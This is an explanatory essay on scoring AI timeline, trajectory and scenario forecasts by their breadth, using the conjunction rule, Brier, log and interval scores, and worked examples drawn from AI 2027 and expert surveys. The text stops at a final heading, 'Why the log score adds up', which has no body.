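# Evaluating AI timeline and trajectory forecasts at their level of generality

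## What AI forecasts claim and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of AI progress are claims about when AI will reach some level of ability, how fast it will improve until then, and what will follow. They date back to the field's founding meeting, the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s, where attendees answered a poll about future progress (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). Current forecasts range from loose statements, such as that AI will automate most research within decades, to month-by-month accounts with dollar figures.

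AI forecasts are hard to compare because they differ in how much they claim. A forecast is easily right if it claims little and almost sure to be wrong somewhere if it claims a great deal, so a count of which forecasts were right mostly measures how much each one claimed. A fair comparison has to establish what each forecast claims and use a score that accounts for how much it claims.

### Timelines, trajectories and scenarios

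A timeline forecast gives a date, or a range of dates with probabilities, for a stated level of ability or effect. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to arrive, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Such dates are soon outdated. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had earlier given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before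 2029.

A trajectory forecast gives a path over time: a curve, a trend or a sequence of events. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that most other AI forecasts did worse because their targets were much less specific than a chess rating. A popular trend to extend today is the time horizon from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review whose text was largely drafted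 by language models, gives the doubling time of this horizon as about seven months between 2019 and 2025.

A trajectory becomes a timeline once someone sets the level at which the milestone counts as reached. The AI Futures Project did this in its second-quarter update for 2026 with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift − 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift − 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The resulting date depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's earlier model, which governs whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially,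 could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, and its authors usually doubt many of its details. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes coding agents setting off a runaway acceleration of AI research. Eli Lifland, one of its co-authors, said in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. On the main points, such as the year and the degree of government involvement, they wrote roughly what they thought most likely. For other details, they had to pick one possibility among many. Lifland recalled giving a probability of maybe 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the story end up with.

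Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have made the story more realistic, because it would have included too few strange events. Lifland's example is a 3% chance each month of something very strange. The best guess for any one month is that nothing strange happens, but the chance of going three years without such an event is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%.

### What makes a claim broad

The generality, or breadth, of a forecast is the size of the set of futures that would make it true. Write Ω for all the ways the future could go. A claim A picks out a subset of Ω, namely the futures in which A holds, and the larger the subset, the more general the claim. If every future that makes B true also makes A true, but not the other way round, then B is strictly nested inside A, and A is the more general. Claims that only overlap have no such obvious order. To say which is broader, one has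 to weight the futures by some agreed reference probability. (A forecaster's own probability will not do, because the breadth of the claim would then change whenever the forecaster's mood did.)

The most familiar way to make a claim broader is to give it a looser date, since "by 2035" allows far more futures than "in March 2027". Claims also differ in how much AI has to do or how large an effect it must have. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". They attribute part of such gaps to wording. They also note that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labor impact until 2045 may both be right, because the researcher is forecasting what a system can do and the economist is forecasting its effect on the economy.

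A forecast's generality is different from the generality of the AI it describes. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it is more general than a Superhuman AI Researcher. A forecast that it will arrive by a given date is therefore narrower. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the AI Futures Project forecasters as giving such an AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while they thought a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that evidence of faster AI research supports a forecast about automated AI research but leaves open whether expertise in everything else will follow.

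A forecaster can also name the actor or leave it open ("some company"), and can commit to a particular technique or leave the route open. Each added detail, like naming a month, gives the forecast another way to be wrong. Adding a condition instead limits the circumstances in which the forecast can be scored. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when superhuman coders would arrive, assuming no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no significant disruption of supply chains. If a government halts AI development, their forecast is neither right nor wrong, but an unconditional forecast would still be scored.

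Four nested claims about the Automated Coder make all this concrete. "By 2030" means before January 1, 2030, and likewise for 2035.

| Name | Claim | What it newly rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 claim | An Automated Coder exists by 2035 | Futures with no Automated Coder before 2035 |
| 2030 claim | An Automated Coder exists by 2030 | First arrival between 2030 and the end of 2034 |
| US claim | An Automated Coder exists by 2030 at a US company | Futures in which only non-US organizations have one by 2030 |
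| March 2027 claim | The first Automated Coder at a US company arrives in March 2027, mainly through training existing kinds of models on longer tasks | Every other month and every other route |

The route in the last line follows Kokotajlo's early reasoning, as Lifland described it to AXRP, that the models were already very good at most things and mainly needed training on work with many steps. Some steps down the ladder narrow the forecast far more than others. Specifying the month and the route rules out nearly all the futures that anyone takes seriously, while adding "at a US company" probably rules out few of them, because the AI Futures Project put Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones.

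A forecast is vague when it is unclear which futures would make it true. A broad forecast can still avoid this, and the 2035 claim is both broad and fairly clear. "High-level machine intelligence by 2047" is vague until someone settles the term. Sarma and colleagues define it in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task and in another as systems that carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Narrow claims can be vague too, and two judges could easily disagree about the word "mainly" in the March 2027 claim. The conditions attached to a forecast can also be unclear. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in its second-quarter update that readers could not tell whether its earlier dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of its authors had been assuming the opposite. Its forecasts now assume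 that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

Confidence in a claim is separate from the claim's breadth. In the same update, Brendan Halstead gave 60% to an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which Halstead thought too confident. The 2030 claim is equally broad at 60% and at 70%. The disagreement over 2027 is also about confidence, since thezvi puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in that year somewhat below 50%, while Lifland and colleagues call it likely.

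### Resolution, probability and calibration

Resolution is the decision, by a stated rule or judge, on whether or how far a forecast came true. For a yes-or-no claim it comes down to one number:

o = 1 if the claim came true, o = 0 if it did not.

- The first Automated Coder appears at a US company in June 2028: the 2030 claim resolves to o = 1.
- In the same future, the March 2027 claim resolves to o = 0.

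Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and unambiguously evaluable to be of much use. The Automated Coder falls a little short of this standard. Its definition depends on what a company would choose if it had to give up either its programmers or its AI. Companies are unlikely to face that choice, so somebody will have to judge from indirect evidence. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus address this problem by writing concrete criteria, but the criteria can change the claim. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus's criteria for artificial general intelligence set a lower bar than many common definitions. More possible futures would meet those criteria, so the Metaculus median of about 2033, as of early 2026, is for a broader claim than the term "artificial general intelligence" suggests.

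A probability forecast attaches a number p between 0 and 1 to a claim, which leaves the rest for its failure:

P(claim true) = p, P(claim false) = 1 − p.

- Halstead on the 2030 claim: 0.60 that it comes true, 0.40 that it does not.
- The group's model on the same claim: 0.70 and 0.30.

No single outcome can show that 60% was the correct number. A long series of forecasts can at least reveal a pattern. A forecaster is well calibrated when, among all the claims to which that forecaster gave probability p, the share that came true is close to p:

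(claims at p that came true) ÷ (all claims at p) ≈ p.

- Of 20 claims at 70%, 14 come true: 14/20 = 0.70, which is good calibration.
- Of 20 claims at 70%, 9 come true: 9/20 = 0.45, which is overconfidence.

Measuring calibration requires many resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the main weaknesses of forecasting general AI. They also warn that Metaculus's strong calibration record on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. Someone who answers 50% to a hundred questions, half of which turn out true, is perfectly calibrated, but the answers don't show which events are more likely than others.

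### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probabilities and the outcomes. For N claims,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)².

It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, and lower is better. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. (The original 1950 version gives figures twice as large, which matters when comparing published scores.) For the 2030 claim alone:

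- If it comes true, Halstead scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the model (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it fails, Halstead scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and the model (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened:

log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome).

Its best value is 0 and everything else is negative, so higher is better.

- If the 2030 claim comes true, Halstead scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 and the model ln 0.7 = −0.36.
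- If it fails, Halstead scores ln 0.4 = −0.92 and the model ln 0.3 = −1.20.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score, where lower is better, suppose a forecaster believes a claim with probability b and reports p. The expected score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − b), so it is smallest at p = b. If b is 60%, reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, reporting 70% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.40. The log score penalizes a report of 100% more heavily, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to what then happens scores minus infinity.

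The Brier and log scores differ most at small probabilities, which are usually appropriate for narrow claims. Suppose the March 2027 claim comes true. A forecaster who gave it 1% has a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 0.1% has 0.998. These scores are nearly the same, although the first forecaster thought the claim ten times as likely. Their log scores are further apart, at −4.6 and −6.9. The log score of a detailed forecast also splits into a part for the broad claim and a part for the details, so it is more useful than the Brier score for comparing forecasts of unequal breadth.

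### Why a hit rate cannot rank forecasters

Many informal assessments skip probabilities and use a hit rate, the share of claims that turn out correct. In the earlier example, where a US company gets the first Automated Coder in June 2028, two forecasters with exactly the same beliefs about AI would have hit rates of 100% and 0% if one had published only the 2035 claim and the other only the March 2027 claim. The gap would come entirely from which claim each chose to publish.

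Scoring by hit rate also rewards evasion, because anyone can improve their rate by moving a deadline from 2030 to 2035 or 2100. A skilled forecaster can still have a low rate if the claims are hard. Someone who picks a month at random from a five-year span is right one time in 60, so ten such guesses should yield about 0.17 hits, and getting two right would be remarkable. On claims that every informed person had put at 99%, even nine hits in ten would be poor.

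Attaching probabilities does not fix this if forecasters choose their own questions. A 99% forecast on the 2035 claim gets a Brier score of 0.0001 if the claim comes true, and a 2% forecast on the March 2027 claim gets 0.0004 if that claim fails. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, but neither forecast may have required much insight.

People who ignore a forecast's breadth tend to make one of two opposite mistakes. One is to reject a broad forecast because some of its details were wrong. In 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario for the following five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of its misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that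 had not happened by April 2025, when the post was published. These misses don't refute a broad claim, such as that AI would advance quickly in those years, and two of them were events that happened sooner than he expected.

Others credit a detailed forecast because its gist was right. The same post, whose author volunteered on *AI 2027*, says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and only then lists the exceptions. The timing of the chip-export prediction was off by about a year and a half. The prediction was right about the direction of policy, but that success should be credited to the broader claim that the United States would restrict chip exports by the end of 2024, which was easier to get right.

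## Why a broad claim should be right more often than a narrow one

The looser version of Kokotajlo's chip-export prediction was easier to get right because a claim is always at least as probable as a more detailed claim that implies it. Broad forecasts should therefore come true at least as often as the narrower ones that imply them, and anyone can use this rule to find some mistakes in forecasts years before the outcome is known.

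### The conjunction rule

Suppose claim B implies claim A, as "in March 2027" implies "by 2030". Then A comes true in every future where B does, and perhaps in others as well:

P(A) = P(B) + P(A without B) ≥ P(B).

The conjunction rule gets its name because a detailed claim is usually a broad claim joined by "and" to some further detail. The top two probabilities on the Automated Coder ladder come from Halstead's forecasts. The other two use inputs invented for illustration.

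- 2035 claim: 80%.
- 2030 claim: 60%.
- US claim: if there is a 90% chance that a US company has an Automated Coder by 2030, given that anyone does, 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%.
- March 2027 claim: with 2% for that month at a US company and an even chance for the route, 0.02 × 0.50 = 1%.

Forecasters can dispute any of these numbers, but they can't consistently give a narrower claim a higher probability than the broader claim it falls under. Someone who gives 60% to the 2030 claim and 65% to the narrower US claim has made a mistake, regardless of how AI develops.

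The rule is hardest on scenarios, because they contain so many details. Take a scenario of ten steps, each 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

The joint probability drops below one half at the fourth step (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). For the complete scenario to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 93%. Each 80% is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened, so the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

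A scenario that fails as a whole can still get most things right. If a scenario had ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of happening, eight would happen on average. The claim that at least seven will happen would have an 88% chance of being right, compared with 11% for the claim that all ten will.

A forecaster's hit rate should therefore be judged against the probability of the claims. A calibrated forecaster who makes 20 claims at 80% should get about 16 right, while one who publishes 20 unrelated ten-step scenarios should see about two come true in full. Ten hits out of 20 would be poor for the first forecaster and astonishing for the second. A narrow claim is also more informative when it comes true, because it rules out more. The 2035 claim ruled out futures with a combined probability of 20%, while the March 2027 claim ruled out 99%.

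The rule applies only when comparing claims by the same forecaster. A well-informed person's narrow claims can still come true more often than an ignorant person's broad ones.

### Accuracy against informativeness

People want forecasts to be specific as well as probable. If only probability mattered, the best forecast would be one that cannot fail, such as "AI will automate research at some point or it won't". Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster tried to measure how much accuracy people will give up for specificity. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), they asked participants to imagine being a senator whose two aides had estimated federal spending on education. One aide answered $20–40 billion and the other $18–20 billion, and the true figure was $22.5 billion. For pairs of estimates like this, participants said which aide they would rather consult in future. A formula that combined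 the size of the error with the width of the range predicted their choices.

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, then ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. In the third, participants learned that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and compared the estimates "140–150" and "50–300". About 90% preferred 140–150, although only the other range contained the answer. The formula that Yaniv and Foster proposed for such preferences is

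L = |t − m| / g + α ln g,

where t is the true value, m the midpoint of the range, g its width and α the weight on informativeness. A lower L means a better estimate. The first term is the error measured in interval widths, so a miss counts for more when the range claimed great precision. The second term grows as the range gets wider. With α = 1:

- 140–150: |159 − 145| / 10 + ln 10 = 1.4 + 2.3 = 3.7
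- 50–300: |159 − 175| / 250 + ln 250 = 0.1 + 5.5 = 5.6

*USDA Interval Forecasts of Corn and Soybean Prices* (Isengildina, Irwin and Good, 2003) reports that α was between 0.6 and 1.2 in the 1995 data, and that the formula's rankings had a correlation of 84% with the participants' own rankings. Seven other formulas fit the data less well, including one based only on whether the range contained the true value.

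This is decent evidence of people's tastes, but the formula would be a bad way to reward forecasters because it can give the best score to a range that misses the truth. If the midpoint is fixed and its error is e, L is lowest where its slope with respect to the width, −e/g² + α/g, is zero, which is at g = e/α. The range contains the truth only if g is at least 2e, so the best-scoring range misses for any α above 0.5. For the midpoint 145 and α = 1, that range is 138–152. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern likewise object that this measure can reward people for giving a range that they know to be wrong.

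The 1995 studies examined people who receive estimates. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) reported three further studies, this time of people who produce estimates. Groups of 43 or 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions, each group using a different method.

| Method | Ranges that contained the truth | Widening needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
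| Choose a scale (century, decade, year and so on) and mark one interval on it | 55% | 9 times |
| Give a range that is 95% certain to contain the answer | 43% | 17 times |
| Give a best guess, plus or minus the expected error | 45% | 15 times |

The people asked for 95% certainty did not give significantly wider ranges than the others. Widened by a factor of 17 around its midpoint, a guess of 200–260 million for the population of the United States would run from below zero to 740 million. Yaniv and Foster suggest that listeners should treat an intuitive range as a sign of how large the error will be, rather than expect it to contain the answer. The data support this fairly well, since people who gave wider ranges on a question tended to make larger errors on it, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82.

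Professional forecasters also give narrow ranges. Isengildina and colleagues examined 17 years of price forecasts from the US Department of Agriculture and found that its pre-harvest ranges for corn contained the final price only 35–65% of the time, depending on the month. The few analysts who answered a survey expected 77–85% on average. One declined to give a figure, saying that a range would have to be huge to deserve even 66% confidence. Under Yaniv and Foster's 1995 formula, the published ranges scored at least as well as ranges widened to match the analysts' stated confidence, a result Isengildina and colleagues called "rational inaccuracy". That goes too far, since the formula was based on students' preferences, and a farmer deciding when to sell may have different ones. The formula also has no term for the extra value of a range that contains the outcome. In a later experiment with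 39 students, *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison* (Isengildina and Mattos, 2015) found that participants would pay about $4 extra for such a range, on a forecast priced at $30.

People may feel the most pressure to be precise when they know least. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how coarse to make their answers and found that those with little knowledge often gave answers too specific to meet their own standard of confidence. Allowing "don't know" as an answer let them avoid this. A forecaster who names a month for the Automated Coder may be under the same pressure, so a precise date is weak evidence of precise knowledge.

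### The interval score

The interval score also trades width against error, but it rewards honesty. For an 80% interval from l to u, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one, the score is

(u − l) + 10 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

Lower is better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval, so it is 2/0.2 = 10 here and 2/0.1 = 20 for a 90% interval.

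Suppose Ana's 80% interval for the arrival of the Automated Coder is 2027–2032 and Ben's is 2027–2047.

| Arrival | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 | 20 |
| 2033 | 5 + 10 × 1 = 15 | 20 |
| 2036 | 5 + 10 × 4 = 45 | 20 |

Ana's narrow range can miss by up to a year and a half and still score better than Ben's wide one, which was right. If it misses by more, Ben's range scores better.

Ana gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose she considers moving the end of her interval one year later. This adds 1 to her score for certain and subtracts 10 if the arrival comes later still. The move is worthwhile only if she thinks a later arrival is more than 10% likely, so her best endpoint is her true 90th percentile. By the same reasoning, her best starting point is her true 10th percentile.

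Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* that this works only when the interval's endpoints are known, stated percentiles. A forecaster asked only for an 80% interval might choose one with a 5% chance that the event comes earlier and a 15% chance that it comes later, and the penalties would then be wrong. They argue that forecasters should instead publish full probability distributions, which the log score can compare. Full distributions also suit AI forecasts because they can include "never" as an outcome. Anyone who gives "never" more than a 10% chance has no finite 90th percentile, so their 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, is infinitely wide.

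### When an improbable claim is worth making

Karl Popper used the conjunction rule in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* to argue for bold theories. "All planets move in circles" implies "all planets move in ellipses", because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. The claim about circles rules out more orbits, so it is more informative and easier to refute, but it cannot be more probable than the claim about ellipses. A scientist who wanted only high probability would end up with theories with almost no content. Popper therefore preferred theories with a lot of content, provided that scientists test them severely and give them up when they fail.

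That is advice about which claims to test, not a reason to believe them beforehand. It also suits laws better than scenarios, because astronomers can test a law of planetary motion again on every orbit, while a scenario for 2027 can be tested only once.

Dorst and Mandelkern defend something closer to everyday forecasting. In their example, Joe has a 45% chance of winning an election, Don 35% and Ron 20%. "Joe will win" is a sensible answer to the question of what will happen, although it is probably false and "Joe or Don" is much safer. They measure the worth of a guess by its probability multiplied by J raised to the share of possible answers that the guess rules out, where J stands for how much the speaker values being informative:

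- "Joe": 0.45 × J^(2/3)
- "Joe or Don": 0.80 × J^(1/3)
- "One of the three": 1

"Joe" is best when J exceeds about 6. At J = 3, "Joe or Don" is best, and at J = 1, committing to nothing is best.

This theory explains some odd findings about confidence intervals. People's 90% intervals typically contain the truth 40–60% of the time, but when people were asked how many of their own ten intervals were correct, they answered six on average, which is roughly accurate. They seem to have given informative guesses knowing that these were less than 90% certain. A reader objected that giving such guesses is still irrational if people understand the task and benefit from being calibrated. Dorst and Mandelkern replied that most of the studies offered no proper reward for calibration, and that a habit that serves people well elsewhere can be reasonable even where it works badly.

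Applying the formula to the ten-step scenario above shows when the theory justifies adding detail. Each step either happens or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers. Stating the first step rules out half of them, and each further step rules out half of the remainder, but every added step also multiplies the probability by 0.8. Adding step k is therefore worthwhile only if J is greater than 1.25 raised to the power 2ᵏ.

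| Step added | Smallest J that justifies it | Probability of the guess so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 64% |
| 3 | 6.0 | 51% |
| 4 | 36 | 41% |
| 5 | 1,262 | 33% |
| 6 | about 1.6 million | 26% |

At the J of about 6 that "Joe will win" requires, the forecaster should state roughly three steps and stop. Dorst and Mandelkern give another example, with 42 candidates, in which the natural guess takes a J of over 2,000, and even that would justify only five steps. So their argument supports naming a most likely course of events in outline, but it does not support ten steps of detail as a best guess. (An author may have other reasons for writing out all ten, such as finding out whether the story hangs together.)

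How informative a claim is also depends on the question. "Joe will win, and he's bald" rules out no more candidates than "Joe will win". A dollar figure for a company's revenue adds nothing to an answer about when AI will automate research, although it may help answer an investor's question.

Choosing to offer a guess is different from thinking it probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason. The invasion made the story feel more plausible by supplying a cause, but adding it could only lower the probability. People may also choose specific answers when broader ones would pay better. Yaniv and Foster describe experiments by Maya Bar-Hillel and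 Efrat Neter in which people guessed that a student belonged to the physics department when they could have guessed natural sciences, even in a study where the broader guess had the higher expected payoff. A vivid scenario can be a reasonable guess and still mislead its author and readers about how likely it is.

### Checking forecasts before they resolve

The conjunction rule can show that a set of forecasts is wrong while every outcome is still open. Suppose someone gives 50% to the 2030 claim and 60% to the US claim, which implies it. Replacing both numbers with 55% improves the total of the two squared errors in every possible future:

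| What happens | Errors at 50% and 60% | Errors at 55% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims come true | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Only the 2030 claim comes true | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Neither comes true | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The best-known violation in AI forecasting is in two survey dates that Sarma and colleagues correctly quote, 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in fall 2023, and mark when the combined forecasts reach 50%. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labor arrives when the same holds for every occupation. For both questions, the survey asked respondents to consider what would be feasible,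 ignoring whether anyone would adopt it, and to leave aside jobs that inherently need a human, such as jury member.

If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation by any given year should then be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by that year, but in the combined forecasts it is less likely.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% in the 2022 survey |
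|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The gap was also more than 60 years in the first survey of the series, in 2016, so it probably isn't an accident of one sample. Grace and colleagues discuss several possible causes but write that they don't know which explanation is correct. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could explain some of the gap, but disruption would have to be very likely to explain all of it. If the chance of full automation by 2047 were 20%, for example, respondents would need to put the chance of disruption at 60% or more to be consistent. Respondents to the question about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.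 Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may have pictured physical work only when reading about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

Framing seems the most likely main cause, because it strongly affected answers in the same survey. Researchers who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance gave a date 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The survey put such variants to different random groups, so the inconsistency may lie between groups rather than within any one researcher's beliefs. Either way, 2047 and 2116 cannot both be right for milestones related in this way, and the rule doesn't show someone using the survey which date to move.

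The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey about a different milestone. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and its panel included AI scientists, economists, other experts, and forecasters with strong track records. The panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. The post gives a median of 2050 for the year in which most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, if they do so before 2100. The definition covers only non-physical work, requires 90% of the tasks in each occupation, and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a human. Those terms are easier to meet than Grace and colleagues' "every task", yet the date is three years later. However, the institute also required a commercially available system and the agreement of a majority,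 and it asked different people, so the later date is not a second violation.

Researchers' forecasts of narrower milestones have done better. Levermore (2023) checked 32 tasks from the 2016 survey in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, published by AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by the time of the check, and judged that ten were. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Making them all 1.5 times slower or faster would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, and shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31 in the one shuffle Levermore tried. The researchers therefore had some idea of both the overall speed and which tasks would come first.

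Levermore said the score unfairly penalizes the researchers for the coarseness of their answers. They had named the years by which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and Levermore looked at what had happened after 5.5 years. If the median answers put 10% at three years and 50% at ten, the forecast for 5.5 years lies somewhere in between, but Levermore rounded it down to 10%. The survey asked when a task would be feasible for a leading lab, but Levermore counted only tasks that an AI had publicly done. A task can be feasible before any AI has publicly done it, so ten is probably an undercount. Levermore also cautioned that accuracy over a few years may not carry over to longer forecasts.

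### Why *AI 2027* is set in 2027

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the kind of AI it describes was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Some readers asked why its authors had chosen a year they thought was too early.

The scenario uses 2027 partly because, according to one co-author, that was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 when the draft was nearly final, and rewriting it would have taken a lot of work. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not an average of the team's, and the others found 2027 plausible enough to go along with it.

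The choice would have been defensible anyway, because the most likely single year (the mode) can come before the median. Forecasts of arrival dates usually have a long tail, since AI can come decades late but only a few years early. Here is an invented forecast of that shape, made in early 2025:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2027 | 20% | 35% |
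| 2028 | 16% | 51% |
| 2029 | 11% | 62% |
| 2030 | 8% | 70% |
| 2031 or later, or never | 30% | 100% |

The median is 2028, but no single year is more likely than 2027. Someone with these beliefs could consistently set a story in 2027 while thinking there is an 80% chance that the year is wrong.

Step-by-step stories also tend to leave out delays. Suppose ten steps take three months each, and each has a 20% chance of being held up for another six months. The single most likely sequence has no delays and ends after 30 months, but it has only an 11% chance of happening. The median number of delays is two, which puts the median finish at 42 months, a year later. An author who writes down the most likely version of every step should expect the real events to take longer.

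So the authors' dates were consistent. They would have contradicted themselves only by giving the 2027 arrival a higher probability than their medians allow. Readers disagreed about whether 2027 was a wise year to present to the public. One critic would have preferred a date between 2028 and 2030, worrying that people would dismiss the authors as wrong once 2027 had passed. Another reader replied that it can be prudent to warn of a serious risk that may come sooner than people expect, even if the chance is below one half. The co-author thinks it is fair to use the most likely year if it isn't far out in the tails of the forecast and the authors are open about the choice. Readers who see only the title are likely to take the year for a prediction, and may then judge the authors on a claim the authors themselves thought would probably turn out false.

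## Scoring a broad and a narrow forecast on one scale

A judge can score a forecaster who gives probabilities for single years and one who gives them only for a longer period on the same scale, because the probabilities for the years in a period add up to a probability for the whole period. Merging detailed outcomes into broader ones is called coarsening. With the log score, the judge can then score the extra detail separately and add the two results.

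### The method and an example

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the possible outcomes in as much detail as either forecaster used. They must not overlap and must cover everything, so a list of dates needs an entry for "later or never".
2. Merge outcomes until both forecasters have given a probability to every group, and no further.
3. Score both forecasts on these groups.
4. Within the group that came true, score the narrower forecast's extra detail against a reference that stands in for what the broad forecaster left out.

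Suppose an Automated Coder arrives in 2029. The general forecaster, G, gave 50% to 2028–2031 without dividing it among the years. The specific forecaster, S, gave 70% to the same period, including 10% to 2029. The two groups of outcomes are "2028–2031" and "any other time, or never". The judge fills in G's missing detail by spreading the 50% evenly over the four years.

| Question | G | S | S's gain over G |
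|---|---|---|---|
| Did it arrive in 2028–2031? | 50% | 70% | log₂(0.70/0.50) = +0.49 |
| If so, was it in 2029? | 25% (even spread) | 14.3% | log₂(0.143/0.25) = −0.81 |
| Did it arrive in 2029? | 12.5% | 10% | log₂(0.10/0.125) = −0.32 |

The gains are in bits because the logarithms have base 2. A forecaster who gives the actual outcome r times as much probability as a rival scores log₂ r bits more, regardless of how either forecast distributes the remaining probability. Doubling the probability therefore adds one bit. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, counts this ease of interpretation among the log score's main advantages. When the rival is a reference forecast, the difference in scores is called the information gain.

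S beat G by 0.49 bits on the broad question but lost 0.81 bits on the years. Only the 0.49 bits compare the stated beliefs of two people. G never gave 12.5% to 2029. That figure came from a rule the judge supplied, so the 0.81 bits count against S's choice of years but don't show that G knew anything about them.

They may also be bad luck. Suppose S had given 20% to each of the other three years. If S's probabilities were exactly right, the detail had a 6 in 7 chance of gaining 0.19 bits and a 1 in 7 chance of losing 0.81, for an average gain of 0.05. Those probabilities would imply very little knowledge of the year, and one bad result is weak evidence about whether even that much was justified. If S had instead put 35% on 2029, half of the period's 70%, the detail would have gained one bit and S would have finished 1.49 ahead.

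### Why the log score adds up

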